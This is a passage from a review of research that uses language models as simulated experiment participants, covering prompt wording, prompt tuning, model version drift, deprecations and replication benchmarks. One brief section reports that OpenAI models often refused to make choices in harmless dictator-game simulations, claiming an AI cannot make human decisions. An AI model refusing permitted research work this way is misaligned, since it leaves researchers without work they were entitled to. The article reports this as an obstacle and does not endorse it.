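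Liu and colleagues found less sensitivity in their benchmark of 12 studies. Their probability alignment score is the probability, given both sets of data, that the human study and the simulation support the same conclusion: a positive effect, a negative effect or none. Suppose the human data make a positive effect 95% probable, a negative one 1% and no effect 4%, and the simulated data give 60%, 10% and 30%. The score is then

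0.95 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.583

The researchers rewrote three parts of the prompt together: the role instruction, the layout of the participant's demographic details, and the task instructions. They tested the original and two paraphrases on two models in two studies, one on anchoring and one on the campus drinking question. For comparison, they also varied the amount of information about the participant, from none to a full life story.

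| Model and study | Range across three wordings (percentage points) | Range across four participant descriptions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, campus drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, campus drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Most of these wording ranges could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues put the sampling error of each model's overall score, an average over 12 studies, at about 1.3 points. The error for a single study would be about 1.3 × √12, or 4.5 points, so the highest and lowest scores from three equivalent wordings would typically differ by nearly 8 points. Only DeepSeek's 13.3-point range on the drinking question is clearly larger. However, the benchmark measures whole conclusions, so it could miss paraphrases that shift individual answers without changing the conclusion.

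The two results are compatible. In REFLEX, simulated participants respond to one another, so a slightly more generous first move can change every later round, whereas most of the tasks Liu and colleagues rebuilt need only one person's answers. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same paraphrases on both kinds of experiment.

Much smaller changes have had larger effects on models' answers to moral dilemmas. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) asked several models, including GPT-3.5, whom a self-driving car should spare, and had them answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most of the models preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed, according to Lin. Rephrasing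 the instruction to respond with one word as a polite question also changed the judgments. The Royal Society's press release on the study, *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, passes on the researchers' advice to check a model's reliability before trying to explain its behaviour.

Lin's review collects some alarming figures on wording, which need to be read with their sources:

| Figure | Where it comes from | What changed |
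|---|---|---|
| Up to 76 percentage points | Three studies, by Guan, He, Sclar and their respective colleagues | Accuracy, when only the format of the prompt differed |
| Over 70% of the time | Oh and Demberg | A model's answers to moral dilemmas |
| Up to 164% | Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* | How often a model assigned one category of moral concern, relative to the baseline |

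All three are extremes, measured on different scales. The first concerns tasks with right answers, which most psychology experiments don't have. The last is a relative change, so a category that a model assigned 5% of the time would rise to about 13%. Researchers can't use these figures to estimate how much a typical paraphrase will change the results of a typical simulated experiment.

GPT-3.5 has also been very stable in some settings. Lin cites a 2024 study in which its answers to a standard personality questionnaire varied less than people's answers do, even across thousands of variations of the prompt. Lin suspects that the model learned fixed associations with these familiar items from its training text, in which case the stability would not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Other work in the review found that personality scores shifted when letters replaced numbers as option labels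 or when the scale ran backwards.

Changing only the answer format can change the result. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five decisions in games about sharing and risk. In one version the models wrote any number in the permitted range, and in the other they picked from 21 listed options. The answers differed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision (55%). Giving the models personas, such as an age or an occupation, changed the results in 36% of comparisons.

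Choosing from a list of options is not always equivalent to answering freely. In the ultimatum game the options went up in steps of five, so GPT-4o could no longer give its usual minimum of $1. And when a model gives the same number every time, even a tiny shift forced by the list counts as statistically significant. The fairest comparison is the public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared fund, because its 21 options covered every whole number from 0 to 20.

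The paper recommends open answers wherever possible. Listed options made GPT-3.5-Turbo's budget choices less consistent in an earlier study, and did the same to the two small models in the paper's own study. For a replication, it is usually better to keep the answer format of the human study. If people ticked one of seven boxes, an open answer may suit the model better but makes its answers harder to compare with theirs.

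### Wordings with a different meaning

Schröder and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which changing a few words should matter, with their 30 altered moral scenarios. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 374 participants in the United States. Each had rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

Schröder and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on psychology experiments. They gave each model the same instructions as the human participants, some example scenarios with ratings, and then the scenarios to rate, and repeated this ten times. They describe gpt-3.5-turbo as the model Dillion's team used, but that team used text-davinci-003.

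| Original | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finds a briefcase and tries to locate its owner | its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Closes the elevator on an elderly neighbour | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
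| Drives an hour out of their way for a friend | a second | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

In eight of the 30 scenarios, people's average rating crossed from one side of the scale to the other, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. The next table gives the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and the correlation between each group's ratings of the original and altered scenarios. A high correlation means the group rated the altered scenarios much like the originals.

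| | Average change in rating | Correlation between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 |

When the instructions were reworded, GPT-3.5's responses shifted about a third as far as people's. Those of GPT-4o-mini, the newer model, shifted even less. For Llama and Centaur, the correlation did not differ significantly from the human one after a correction for multiple tests, but their responses still shifted little more than half as far as people's.

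Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similarity of text rather than meaning, but the item ratings suggest a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's disapproval of the traps fell by more than two points when the victims became rats, so it responded to the change in meaning in that case, though by too little. Several of the altered scenarios are also very odd, such as helping a neighbour paint his dog, and a model may treat such a sentence as a mistake and rate a more ordinary version instead. The instructions included a warning that strange items were not mistakes, to try to prevent this.

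The oddness also affects the human data. For many altered items, people's average was close to zero, with a standard deviation above two points. This can mean that people were divided or puzzled, and it is harder for a simulation to match than a shared judgment. But the items about the prisoners, the cats and the briefcase are clear, and GPT-4o-mini's answers hardly changed on two of those three. All four models tested are older, so it is unclear how current models would do.

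### People react to wording too

A defender of simulated participants can reply that people's answers also change with wording. The best-known example is a problem Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 lives. When one programme "saves 200" for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% of people choose the certain one. When the same programmes are described as letting 400 people die for certain or offering a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, only 22% do. The outcomes are identical, so a simulated participant who gave the same answer to both would be more logical than people and so simulate them less accurately. Liu and colleagues found that their simulated participants often did this, preferring the certain programme under both wordings.

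The reply is therefore right that stability alone is the wrong standard. A paraphrase should change the model's answers where it changes people's answers, and only there. But this does not justify every change in the model's answers. In REFLEX, Zheng and colleagues reworded only the line that tells the model what role to play. Human participants never read such a line, so there is no human reaction for the model to match.

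A model that shares a human bias may still fail to reproduce human results if its bias is much stronger. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports biases that are stronger in the models than in people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news article on the study, the models consistently preferred doing nothing to acting and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A model that leans towards "no" can reverse its advice when the question changes from whether to take an action to whether to refrain from it.

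The way to settle the matter for a given experiment is to give several wordings to people as well as to the model. The researcher assigns each person at random to one wording and one condition, then calculates the effect of the condition separately for each wording. Invented results for two models might look like this, with each figure a Cohen's d:

| | People | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
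| Original wording | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| First paraphrase | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| Second paraphrase | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model X gives effects that are too large, but by the same amount under each wording, and it follows the small differences between wordings seen in people, so its error is predictable enough to correct. Model Y matches people exactly on the original wording, but only by coincidence, and anyone who tried only that wording would choose it over model X. A researcher who can easily try many prompts will eventually find a coincidental match like this.

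Zheng's and Liu's teams compared every paraphrase with the same published human result, so neither can show whether the new wording would have changed people's responses. Schröder and colleagues collected human ratings of both versions, but only for scenarios whose meaning had changed. Testing whether a paraphrase changes an effect in people takes a large sample. About 200 people, split between two conditions, give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. Detecting a difference between an effect of 0.6 under one wording and 0.2 under another takes about 800, because each effect is estimated from half the sample and the difference between them includes the error of both.

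## Tuning prompts by hand, and whether others can repeat the result

Testing a second wording on people requires recruiting a second sample. With GPT-3.5, another try took minutes and cost very little, so researchers could easily do interactive prompt engineering, which means running a prompt, reading the answers, changing a phrase and running it again until the answers look right. "Right" usually means close to a human result the researcher already knows, in which case each edit carries some of that result into the prompt. A close match at the end shows that some prompt can reproduce the human data, but not whether the model would have predicted those data without help.

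### Asking for human-looking data

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They take longer when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Crump (2023), in *Simulation 1*, described 24 such items in words to gpt-3.5-turbo and asked for an ink colour and a reaction time in milliseconds for each. The model generated these times as text, and nobody measured them. Of 25 runs, 23 produced usable data, and in 22 of those the mismatched items had the longer average time. The prompt had named the Stroop task, so a model trained on text about the task could be expected to reproduce the effect. The data were recognisably artificial because every run scored 100% and most of the reaction times ended in zero.

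In the same data, the Stroop effect was smaller right after a mismatched item (p < 0.001), a subtler human pattern that the prompt had not mentioned. But the program had shuffled the items once and given every run the same list, so the same items followed a mismatch each time. Something else about those items, or their places in the list, could have produced the difference.

For *Simulation 2* (2023), Crump changed the prompt to specify accuracy between 80% and 95%, and reaction times that "look like real human data and end in different numbers". The simulated times then ended in all ten digits, and their distribution came closer to the human one, which has a long tail of slow responses. Accuracy only partly followed the instruction. It stayed at 100% on matched items, while on mismatched items it varied widely from run to run and often fell outside the requested range.

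After this edit, the final digits show only that the model can follow an instruction about digits, so they are no longer evidence about its picture of people. The new sentences did not mention the Stroop effect, which came out much as before and is as good evidence as it was in the first simulation.

Describing the expected results in the prompt could also fail to reproduce them. People read words faster than they name colours, show little or no Stroop effect when reading, and respond faster when they repeat a task than when they switch between the two. An earlier simulation had produced none of these patterns, so the prompt in Crump's *Simulation 8* (2023) described all three and instructed the model to generate data that matched them. Crump used a version of gpt-3.5-turbo that could take longer prompts, and 14 of 15 runs were usable. The Stroop effect was about the same size for reading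 as for colour naming, and repeating a task did not improve speed or accuracy. Colour naming was less accurate than reading, which was the only difference in the same direction as in people.

This failure is more informative than a success would have been, because the prompt asked for the patterns and would have explained them if they had appeared. At least with this prompt, the model could not write 48 reaction times that depended on both the current item and the one before it. Crump concludes, "Perhaps additional prompt modification would produce such a result." The same could be said of any failed simulation, so unless researchers agree on when to stop changing the prompt, no failure can count as evidence against the model.

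Crump put each simulation online as a numbered notebook with its code, including the failures, so readers can see which features came from the model and which came from the prompt. If a paper printed only the last prompt, readers could not tell whether it had worked on the first attempt.

### Trial and error against one yardstick

Researchers also tune prompts in work without simulated participants. Tabone and de Winter, for example, used gpt-3.5-turbo to score survey comments. Their 992 respondents had rated and commented on nine designs for augmented-reality signals that tell pedestrians whether it is safe to cross in front of a vehicle. The model scored the comments on each design, and the researchers correlated the nine average scores with the nine average ratings.

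Their first prompt gave a correlation of 0.975. By trial and error they raised it to 0.993 with a shorter prompt that left out the background and asked for a score from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10. They then scored about 200 random batches of comments per design, tried 24 prompts, and reached 0.997. They used the same nine ratings to choose the prompt and to report how well it did.

The tuning did little harm here, because the first prompt was already close to perfect. The scores from the 0.993 prompt also correlated at 0.996 with those from VADER, a method that rates text from a fixed word list and played no part in choosing the prompt. VADER itself correlated at 0.992 with the ratings, so the tuning brought the language model level with a word list. With only nine designs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.975 runs from about 0.88 to 0.995, so the gains are hard to tell from luck.

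Batch size mattered far more. When Tabone and de Winter submitted all 992 comments on a design at once, the correlation dropped to 0.724. If a researcher had started there, adjusted the set-up until the correlation passed 0.99, and published only the final version, readers would not know how much the result depended on batch size.

### Twenty prompts and one false effect

The risk is easy to calculate when the conditions of an experiment make no difference to the model. A test at the usual 5% level will still report an effect for one prompt in twenty, on average. The probability that k independent prompts all give a clean result is 0.95ᵏ, so the probability of at least one false effect is

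1 − 0.95ᵏ

With 20 prompts, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.358, or 64%. If the researcher accepts only an effect in the same direction as the human one, each prompt has a 2.5% chance of producing it, and the overall chance falls to 40%. Results from slight edits of one prompt are not independent, which lowers both figures. But a researcher who edits until the output looks right may try more than 20 prompts, which raises them.

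With people, the usual cure for a chance finding is a larger sample. Here it does nothing, because 5% of such tests come out significant at any sample size. It does harm if the wording itself moves the effect, as the studies of paraphrases suggest. The effect under wording v is then

d_v = d + w_v

where d is the average effect over all reasonable wordings and w_v is whatever this particular wording adds. With n runs per condition, the estimate of d_v has a standard error of about √(2/n). More runs shrink that error, but w_v is part of the thing they estimate. Suppose that d is zero and that w_v varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of prompts that give a significant effect is then:

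| Runs per condition | If wording has no influence | If wording shifts d by 0.2 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 89% |

The largest of 20 such effects would average about d = 0.37, a respectable size for a psychology experiment, and the huge sample would make it look certain. A stricter significance threshold guards against chance but not against the wording effect w_v. Using more wordings does help if the researcher averages the results instead of picking the best one, because the average over m wordings estimates d with an error of about 0.2/√m, or 0.045 for 20 wordings.

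### One sample built 252 ways

Prompt wording is only one of the choices researchers make. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much a result depends on choices that few readers would question. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

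Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. These configurations combined nine models, several settings of temperature or reasoning effort (how much a model works through a question before answering), three levels of personal detail, and three ways of presenting the items. The simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, with an average of 0.21. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported a clear negative relationship, none, or a very strong positive one.

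Changing the temperature alone was enough to change the answer. These are the correlations from gpt-3.5-turbo when it had extensive personal details and saw the items one at a time:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The estimate at temperature 1 was the most accurate in the study, but a researcher would have had no reason to avoid the other settings. Some of this variation is noise. With 85 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference between 0.17 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance. But noise can't explain the full range, because the correlation still ran from −0.40 to 0.78 across the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0, where repeated runs hardly vary.

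Cummins also repeatedly split the 85 people at random into halves and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, against 0.26 for the simulated samples, so a typical configuration did almost as well as 42 real people. But the best configuration, GPT-5-nano at high reasoning effort, had no information about the people it was simulating, and the top seven had at most minimal details, so their success can't come from imitating those 85 people.

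The configurations that ranked the 85 people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to be slightly less accurate on the correlation between the two questionnaires. This undermines the idea of finding one good configuration and keeping it.

In a second study, Cummins applied the same method to a published success. In 2023 Lisa Argyle's team had used GPT-3 to fill in missing answers from an American election survey, then compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the real and simulated data. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins repeated the exercise on 500 respondents with 66 configurations, 53 of which gave enough usable answers, and the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The highest came from gpt-3.5-turbo at temperature 1.5, but its average error was 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the original GPT-3 sample, so which of the two was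 better depends on the measure. In the questionnaire study, gpt-3.5-turbo at the same temperature, with full personal details, had done worse than about three quarters of the configurations at recovering the correlation.

### The case for adjustable prompts

The economist John Horton has argued since 2023 that the freedom to change a prompt is a strength. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023, revised February 2026) compare a language model to the rational, self-interested person of economic theory. Economists know that this person doesn't exist, but they assume a budget and some preferences and work out what follows. The three argue that researchers can use a simulated participant in the same way, and that its fidelity to people "is not fixed" because they can always rewrite its instructions. Horton, Filippas and Manning have a financial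 interest in a company whose software runs such simulations.

Their best evidence comes from dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of sharing money with another. With no further instructions, four models chose quite differently from the people in a 2002 study. The researchers then created three types of player with one sentence each: one that cared only about its own payoff, one only about the total payoff, and one only about fairness. The models followed these sentences closely in nearly every game. The researchers next looked for the mixture of types whose combined choices best matched people's choices in six games. For GPT-4o, this mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness.

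In one of those games, the player can take 400 and leave the other person 400, or take 375 and leave 750. Self-interested and fair players choose the first option, and players who care about the total choose the second. If every type plays as instructed, 63% of the GPT-4o sample would choose the first option, compared with the 52% of people who chose it.

Horton and colleagues then kept the mixtures fixed and applied them to new games with a different structure, in which two players move one after the other. Averaged over the models, the squared error fell from 0.182 without the types to 0.094 with them. The typical gap between simulated and human choices shrank from about 43 percentage points to about 31. That gap is still large, and in some games the mixture did worse than the model without types.

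The researchers tuned openly, and this was legitimate because they fitted a few numbers to some human data and then tested them on other human data, which was not done with Crump's digits. Another experiment in the same paper lacks that second step. In a 1986 survey of Canadians, about 82% judged it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian. It always called the rise unfair when given a left-leaning identity, and was more tolerant when given one further right. The researchers speculate that the original respondents, who lived in Toronto and Vancouver, may have leaned left. Nobody knows those respondents' politics, so a researcher could choose a mixture of identities that gives 82%, and the match would prove nothing.

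The claim that views on price rises follow political identity is better supported. The researchers repeated the shovel question in ten languages, in ten versions with other goods and events, and in ten that GPT-4 had written to provoke different answers. The left-leaning identities did not find the price rises fairer than the right-leaning ones did in any of these sets. The paper reports all the versions together, so readers need not wonder whether the researchers picked the best. The researchers present simulation as a way to generate and pilot ideas, and say that the results still need confirmation from people.

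### Safeguards

Although their conclusions differ, Horton and Cummins both accept that someone has to choose the set-up, and both want it tested on data that played no part in the choice.

The simplest safeguard is to tune a prompt only on its validity rate (the share of permitted answers), as Aher and colleagues did. A program can print how many runs gave a permitted answer and hide the answers themselves, which removes the temptation to choose a wording for its results. A phrase that reduces refusals may still shift the answers, so the final report should also include results under the earlier wording, if enough of its answers were valid.

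Preregistration, which Park and colleagues used for their fourteen studies, extends the idea to the whole study. Besides the hypotheses and tests, the plan for a simulation needs to fix the things that a researcher could quietly adjust later:

- the complete prompt, with the instructions about format
- the dated model version and its settings
- the number of runs, and the rule for discarding answers
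- the human result that will serve as the standard
- the level of fidelity that will count as success

Cummins also recommends registering the set of alternative configurations. But simulated pilots cost so little that a researcher can run the entire experiment as a pilot, adjust the prompt and register the version that worked. Pilots should therefore use a different study from the one under test, and the registered plan should list them.

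Where a researcher does want to tune on outcomes, some of the human data must stay out of reach until the end. Cummins tried this on his own two studies. He split the respondents into halves, picked the configuration that fitted the first half best, and tried it on the second:

| | Fit in the first half | Fit in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires (85 people) | error of 0.003 | error of 0.381 |
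| Election survey (500 people) | correlation of 0.877 | correlation of 0.804 |

In the questionnaire study, the near-perfect fit was due to chance. The human correlation was 0.165 in one half and 0.357 in the other, so the winning configuration had matched the noise in about 42 people. With 250 people per half, most of the fit remained. Holding back data works only if each part is large enough to measure the human result being matched. Even then, it shows only that a set-up works for other people answering the same questions. Horton's test on different games is harder and more relevant to simulating a study that nobody has run.

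Finally, a paper should report every variant. The standard way is a specification curve, a chart that orders the results of all configurations from lowest to highest, so readers can see whether the published figure is typical or extreme. Alternatively, a study can avoid choosing a single configuration. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave each simulated participant a random combination of incidental features: upper or lower case, the labels for the two choices, their order, the partner's pronoun, and whether the model had to explain itself. The quirks of any one wording then add scatter, as differences among people do, and can't determine the result alone.

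### Three versions of GPT-3.5 in the same game

Even if the researcher takes all these precautions, a colleague who copies the published prompt exactly may get a different result, because the model has changed while keeping the same name.

Phelps and Russell tested whether results from the same prompts hold across versions of a model. They wrote 15 short role descriptions, such as a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader", and sorted them into five groups, one of them neutral. Their 450 simulated participants, 90 per group, played a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a programmed partner. They ran the same games on three snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March (0301), June (0613) and November 2023 (1106). They had predicted that the snapshots would cooperate equally often, but the cooperation rates differed.

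The table compares two partners, one that defects every time and one that starts by cooperating and then copies the participant's last move. It gives the odds of cooperating with the copying partner divided by the odds of cooperating with the defector. A value of 1 means the partner's behaviour made no difference.

| Role | 0301 | 0613 | 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Cooperative | 3.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
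| Neutral | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Selfish | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

If an altruist cooperates with the defector half the time, an odds ratio of 6.2 means it cooperates with the copying partner 86% of the time, and a ratio of 2.0 means 66%. Someone who ran the experiment on 0613 would report that simulated altruists punish exploitation severely. On 1106 the altruists cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, which looks much more like unconditional kindness. By the strict threshold that Phelps and Russell used, competitive participants treated the defector and the copying partner differently only on 0613 among the three snapshots.

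The broad pattern held up better across versions. Altruistic and cooperative roles cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones, and in a single-round dictator game all three snapshots responded to the roles in much the same way. The versions differed mostly in how a role interacts with a partner's behaviour, which is the kind of detail people run repeated games to study. Phelps and Russell attribute the differences to more reinforcement learning from human feedback in the later versions. That fits the altruists' behaviour on 1106, but it doesn't explain why 0613 differs from both the version before it and the version after.

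### Names that move

Many researchers publish simulations without reporting which of these versions they used. Work in the ChatGPT window is the hardest to trace, because users couldn't choose a dated snapshot and successive edits to a prompt survive only if the researcher saves the chats. Tabone and de Winter did part of their study there, comparing 21 pairs of transcripts in separate chats on 16 January 2023. They printed the prompts and the date, which is about as much as a user could record.

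The API makes it easier to identify which model was used, but only if the researcher requests a snapshot by its full name. Crump's first two notebooks are dated 27 June 2023 and call plain "gpt-3.5-turbo". OpenAI had released 0613 two weeks earlier, so it is unclear whether 0301 or 0613 generated the simulated reaction times. OpenAI switched the plain name to a different snapshot again in early 2024. A forum thread, *Will gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 be unusable soon after 0125 launch?*, quotes OpenAI's public announcement that the name would switch from 0613 to 0125 two weeks after the new version came out. A researcher's program that used the plain name would have kept running without an error, but its later answers would have come from a different model.

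Microsoft, which sold the same models through Azure, similarly moved customers who had chosen automatic updates to 0125 from 13 November 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. Current models have the same problem. OpenAI wrote in its *Changelog* on 24 November 2026 that the model behind the name "chat-latest" "will be regularly updated". A researcher who repeats a simulated survey every few months under such a name may mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

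### Repeating Horton's study

In October 2023 Joon Sung Park, a Stanford researcher (not the Park of the fourteen psychology studies), tried to repeat part of Horton's paper, which was then six months old. In *Reproducibility Report for Homo Silicus Study by John Horton*, Park (2023) planned to rerun the dictator games and the snow shovel scenario with the same model and settings as the original, and added GPT-4 and Mistral, a model whose files anyone can download. The report is a draft, marked as work in progress.

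Horton's paper did not give every prompt in full, so Park had to write the missing parts. The general trends still appeared. Left-leaning identities again found the price rise less fair, and replacing "raises the price" with "changes the price" again made little difference. But in the dictator games, both OpenAI models often refused to choose, on the grounds that an AI can't make human decisions. Park presumes that OpenAI had changed the models to make them safer and less human-like. The prompts he wrote himself could also have contributed, and without Horton's full wording there was no way to separate the two explanations. Mistral never refused, but it largely ignored the personas and did not reproduce Horton's results.

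Horton's paper has since become hard to repeat in another way, because the 2026 revision moves the original GPT-3 results to an appendix, calls those models "woefully out-of-date", and bases its argument on newer ones. A reader who follows a 2023 citation to the current text will find different models and different data under the same title. Horton and colleagues now publish the code and prompts for every experiment, which anyone can rerun on almost any model. Others can therefore repeat the procedure, but the GPT-3 results can be checked only from whatever records survive.

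### What is left of GPT-3.5

OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5 from its standard API in stages over more than two years. The dates for the last versions come from OpenAI's deprecations page, and those for 0301 and 0613 come from a list a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Version | Shut down | Some studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | before the versions below | Griffin, Park, Dillion and their colleagues |
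| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and -0613 | 13 September 2024 | Phelps and Russell |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 | Phelps and Russell |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and the plain name gpt-3.5-turbo | 23 October 2026 | Cummins |
| versions that customers had trained further | 23 October 2026 | |

Azure customers kept 0301 and 0613 until January 2025, so for a few months whether a researcher could repeat a study depended on which company they paid. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's page says that some customers may be able to arrange private capacity for a model after its shutdown, through the sales team, but few people who want to check a psychology paper will do that.

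Later studies are also losing their models. Seven of the nine models in Cummins's questionnaire study were OpenAI's. Three of them, including gpt-3.5-turbo, shut down on 23 October 2026, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on 11 December, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 14 January 2027. After that, anyone rerunning his 252 configurations will have only two of the models, a Llama and a DeepSeek, which remain usable because their developers released the files. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but it announced GPT-4o's shutdown only three months ahead.

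Models that researchers can download and keep are the best protection against this. In 2023, Park's experience with Mistral was a good reason to hesitate to use them, but that reason is weaker now that Llama-3-70B, another downloadable model, has followed nearly all of Horton's personas in the dictator games.

Checking work already done on closed models depends on the saved output. Cummins could recompute the correlation of 0.72 for the election survey years after OpenAI replaced GPT-3, because the model's answers had been saved. Where researchers kept only averages, nobody can check how they discarded invalid answers or whether a different analysis would change the finding. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had archived outputs and logs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.

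## Later models tested on many experiments at once

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-3.5, but its failures still matter if newer models share them. Park and colleagues tested one model and had only eight usable studies. Since 2024, several teams have tested newer models on dozens or hundreds of published effects at once, which gives a more precise success rate and shows which kinds of experiment the models get wrong.

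### Scenario experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, drew ten articles at random from each of five psychology and management journals. The articles, from 2015 to 2024, contained 154 scenario experiments, in which people read about a situation and report what they would think or do. The researchers gave GPT-4 the original materials at temperature 1 and collected 82,870 runs, about one and a half for every human participant.

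They applied the usual replication standard to the effects that had been significant in people, and scored main effects separately from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

| | Main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | 317 of 417 (76.0%) | 39 of 83 (47.0%) |
| Same direction, significant or not | 80.6% | 61.8% |

The 76% is twice the rate that Park and colleagues found for text-davinci-003, but the newer model may not explain the whole difference. Cui and colleagues replaced any article whose studies depended on priming (small cues meant to influence people without their noticing), personal memories, physical behaviour or group interaction. Several of the effects that Park's team tested had also failed to replicate in people.

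GPT-4 did much worse on effect sizes. Only 19.44% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Even a perfect rerun would miss sometimes, because the original estimate has its own sampling error. If a rerun has k times the original sample, its interval should contain the original estimate with probability

P(|Z| < 1.96 / √(1 + k))

where Z is a standard normal variable. For k = 1.5 this gives about 78%, four times what GPT-4 achieved. The simulated effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the originals.

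GPT-4 also produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At these rates, if a researcher simulated 100 experiments, 50 of which would give a significant effect in people, the simulation would give a significant result for 38 of those 50 and about 36 of the other 50. About half of the simulation's significant results would then match a significant effect in people, which is no better than guessing. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, so the true figure could be higher. Cui and colleagues accept both explanations, that GPT-4 amplifies weak effects and that it invents effects.

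Their revised version, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, covers GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Replication rates ranged from 73% to 81% for main effects and from 46% to 63% for interactions. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, quote these ranges but wrongly attribute them to GPT-4 alone. Tsinghua University stresses the high consistency with human results in its notice of the publication, *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

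Simulations also did worse on interactions in media research. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 published main effects, again 76%, but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). The model was Claude 3.5, according to *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of such work. Interactions replicate poorly in people too, partly because detecting them takes large samples. Sample size is less likely to explain the simulation's failures, since researchers can simulate as many participants as they want, but some of the original interactions may have been false positives.

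Larger models have generally done better on such tests. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran nine laboratory experiments from operations management on 11 models, including GPT-3.5, with a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters replicated three of the nine, while the 72-billion version replicated seven. Nearly every model failed to replicate at least one experiment, most often a study of how waiting time affects what customers buy.

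### Effects that have held up in people

Liu and colleagues scored only hypotheses that later, independent human studies had supported, so that models would not be marked down for missing effects that were never real. Their benchmark has 45 such hypotheses, from 12 classic studies published between 1946 and 2003. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 6,588 simulated participants per set-up.

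The probability alignment score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. Its average ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across all models and set-ups. Liu and colleagues calculated that rerunning the human studies with their original sample sizes would give a score of 0.85 if the published effects were exactly right. The models' scores on individual tests were very uneven, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1.

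When the human study found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. If both figures applied to the same effects, fewer than one in four simulated effects would have the right direction and roughly the right size.

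A second measure, the effect consistency score, compares the sizes directly. In its simplest form it is

1 − MSE / V

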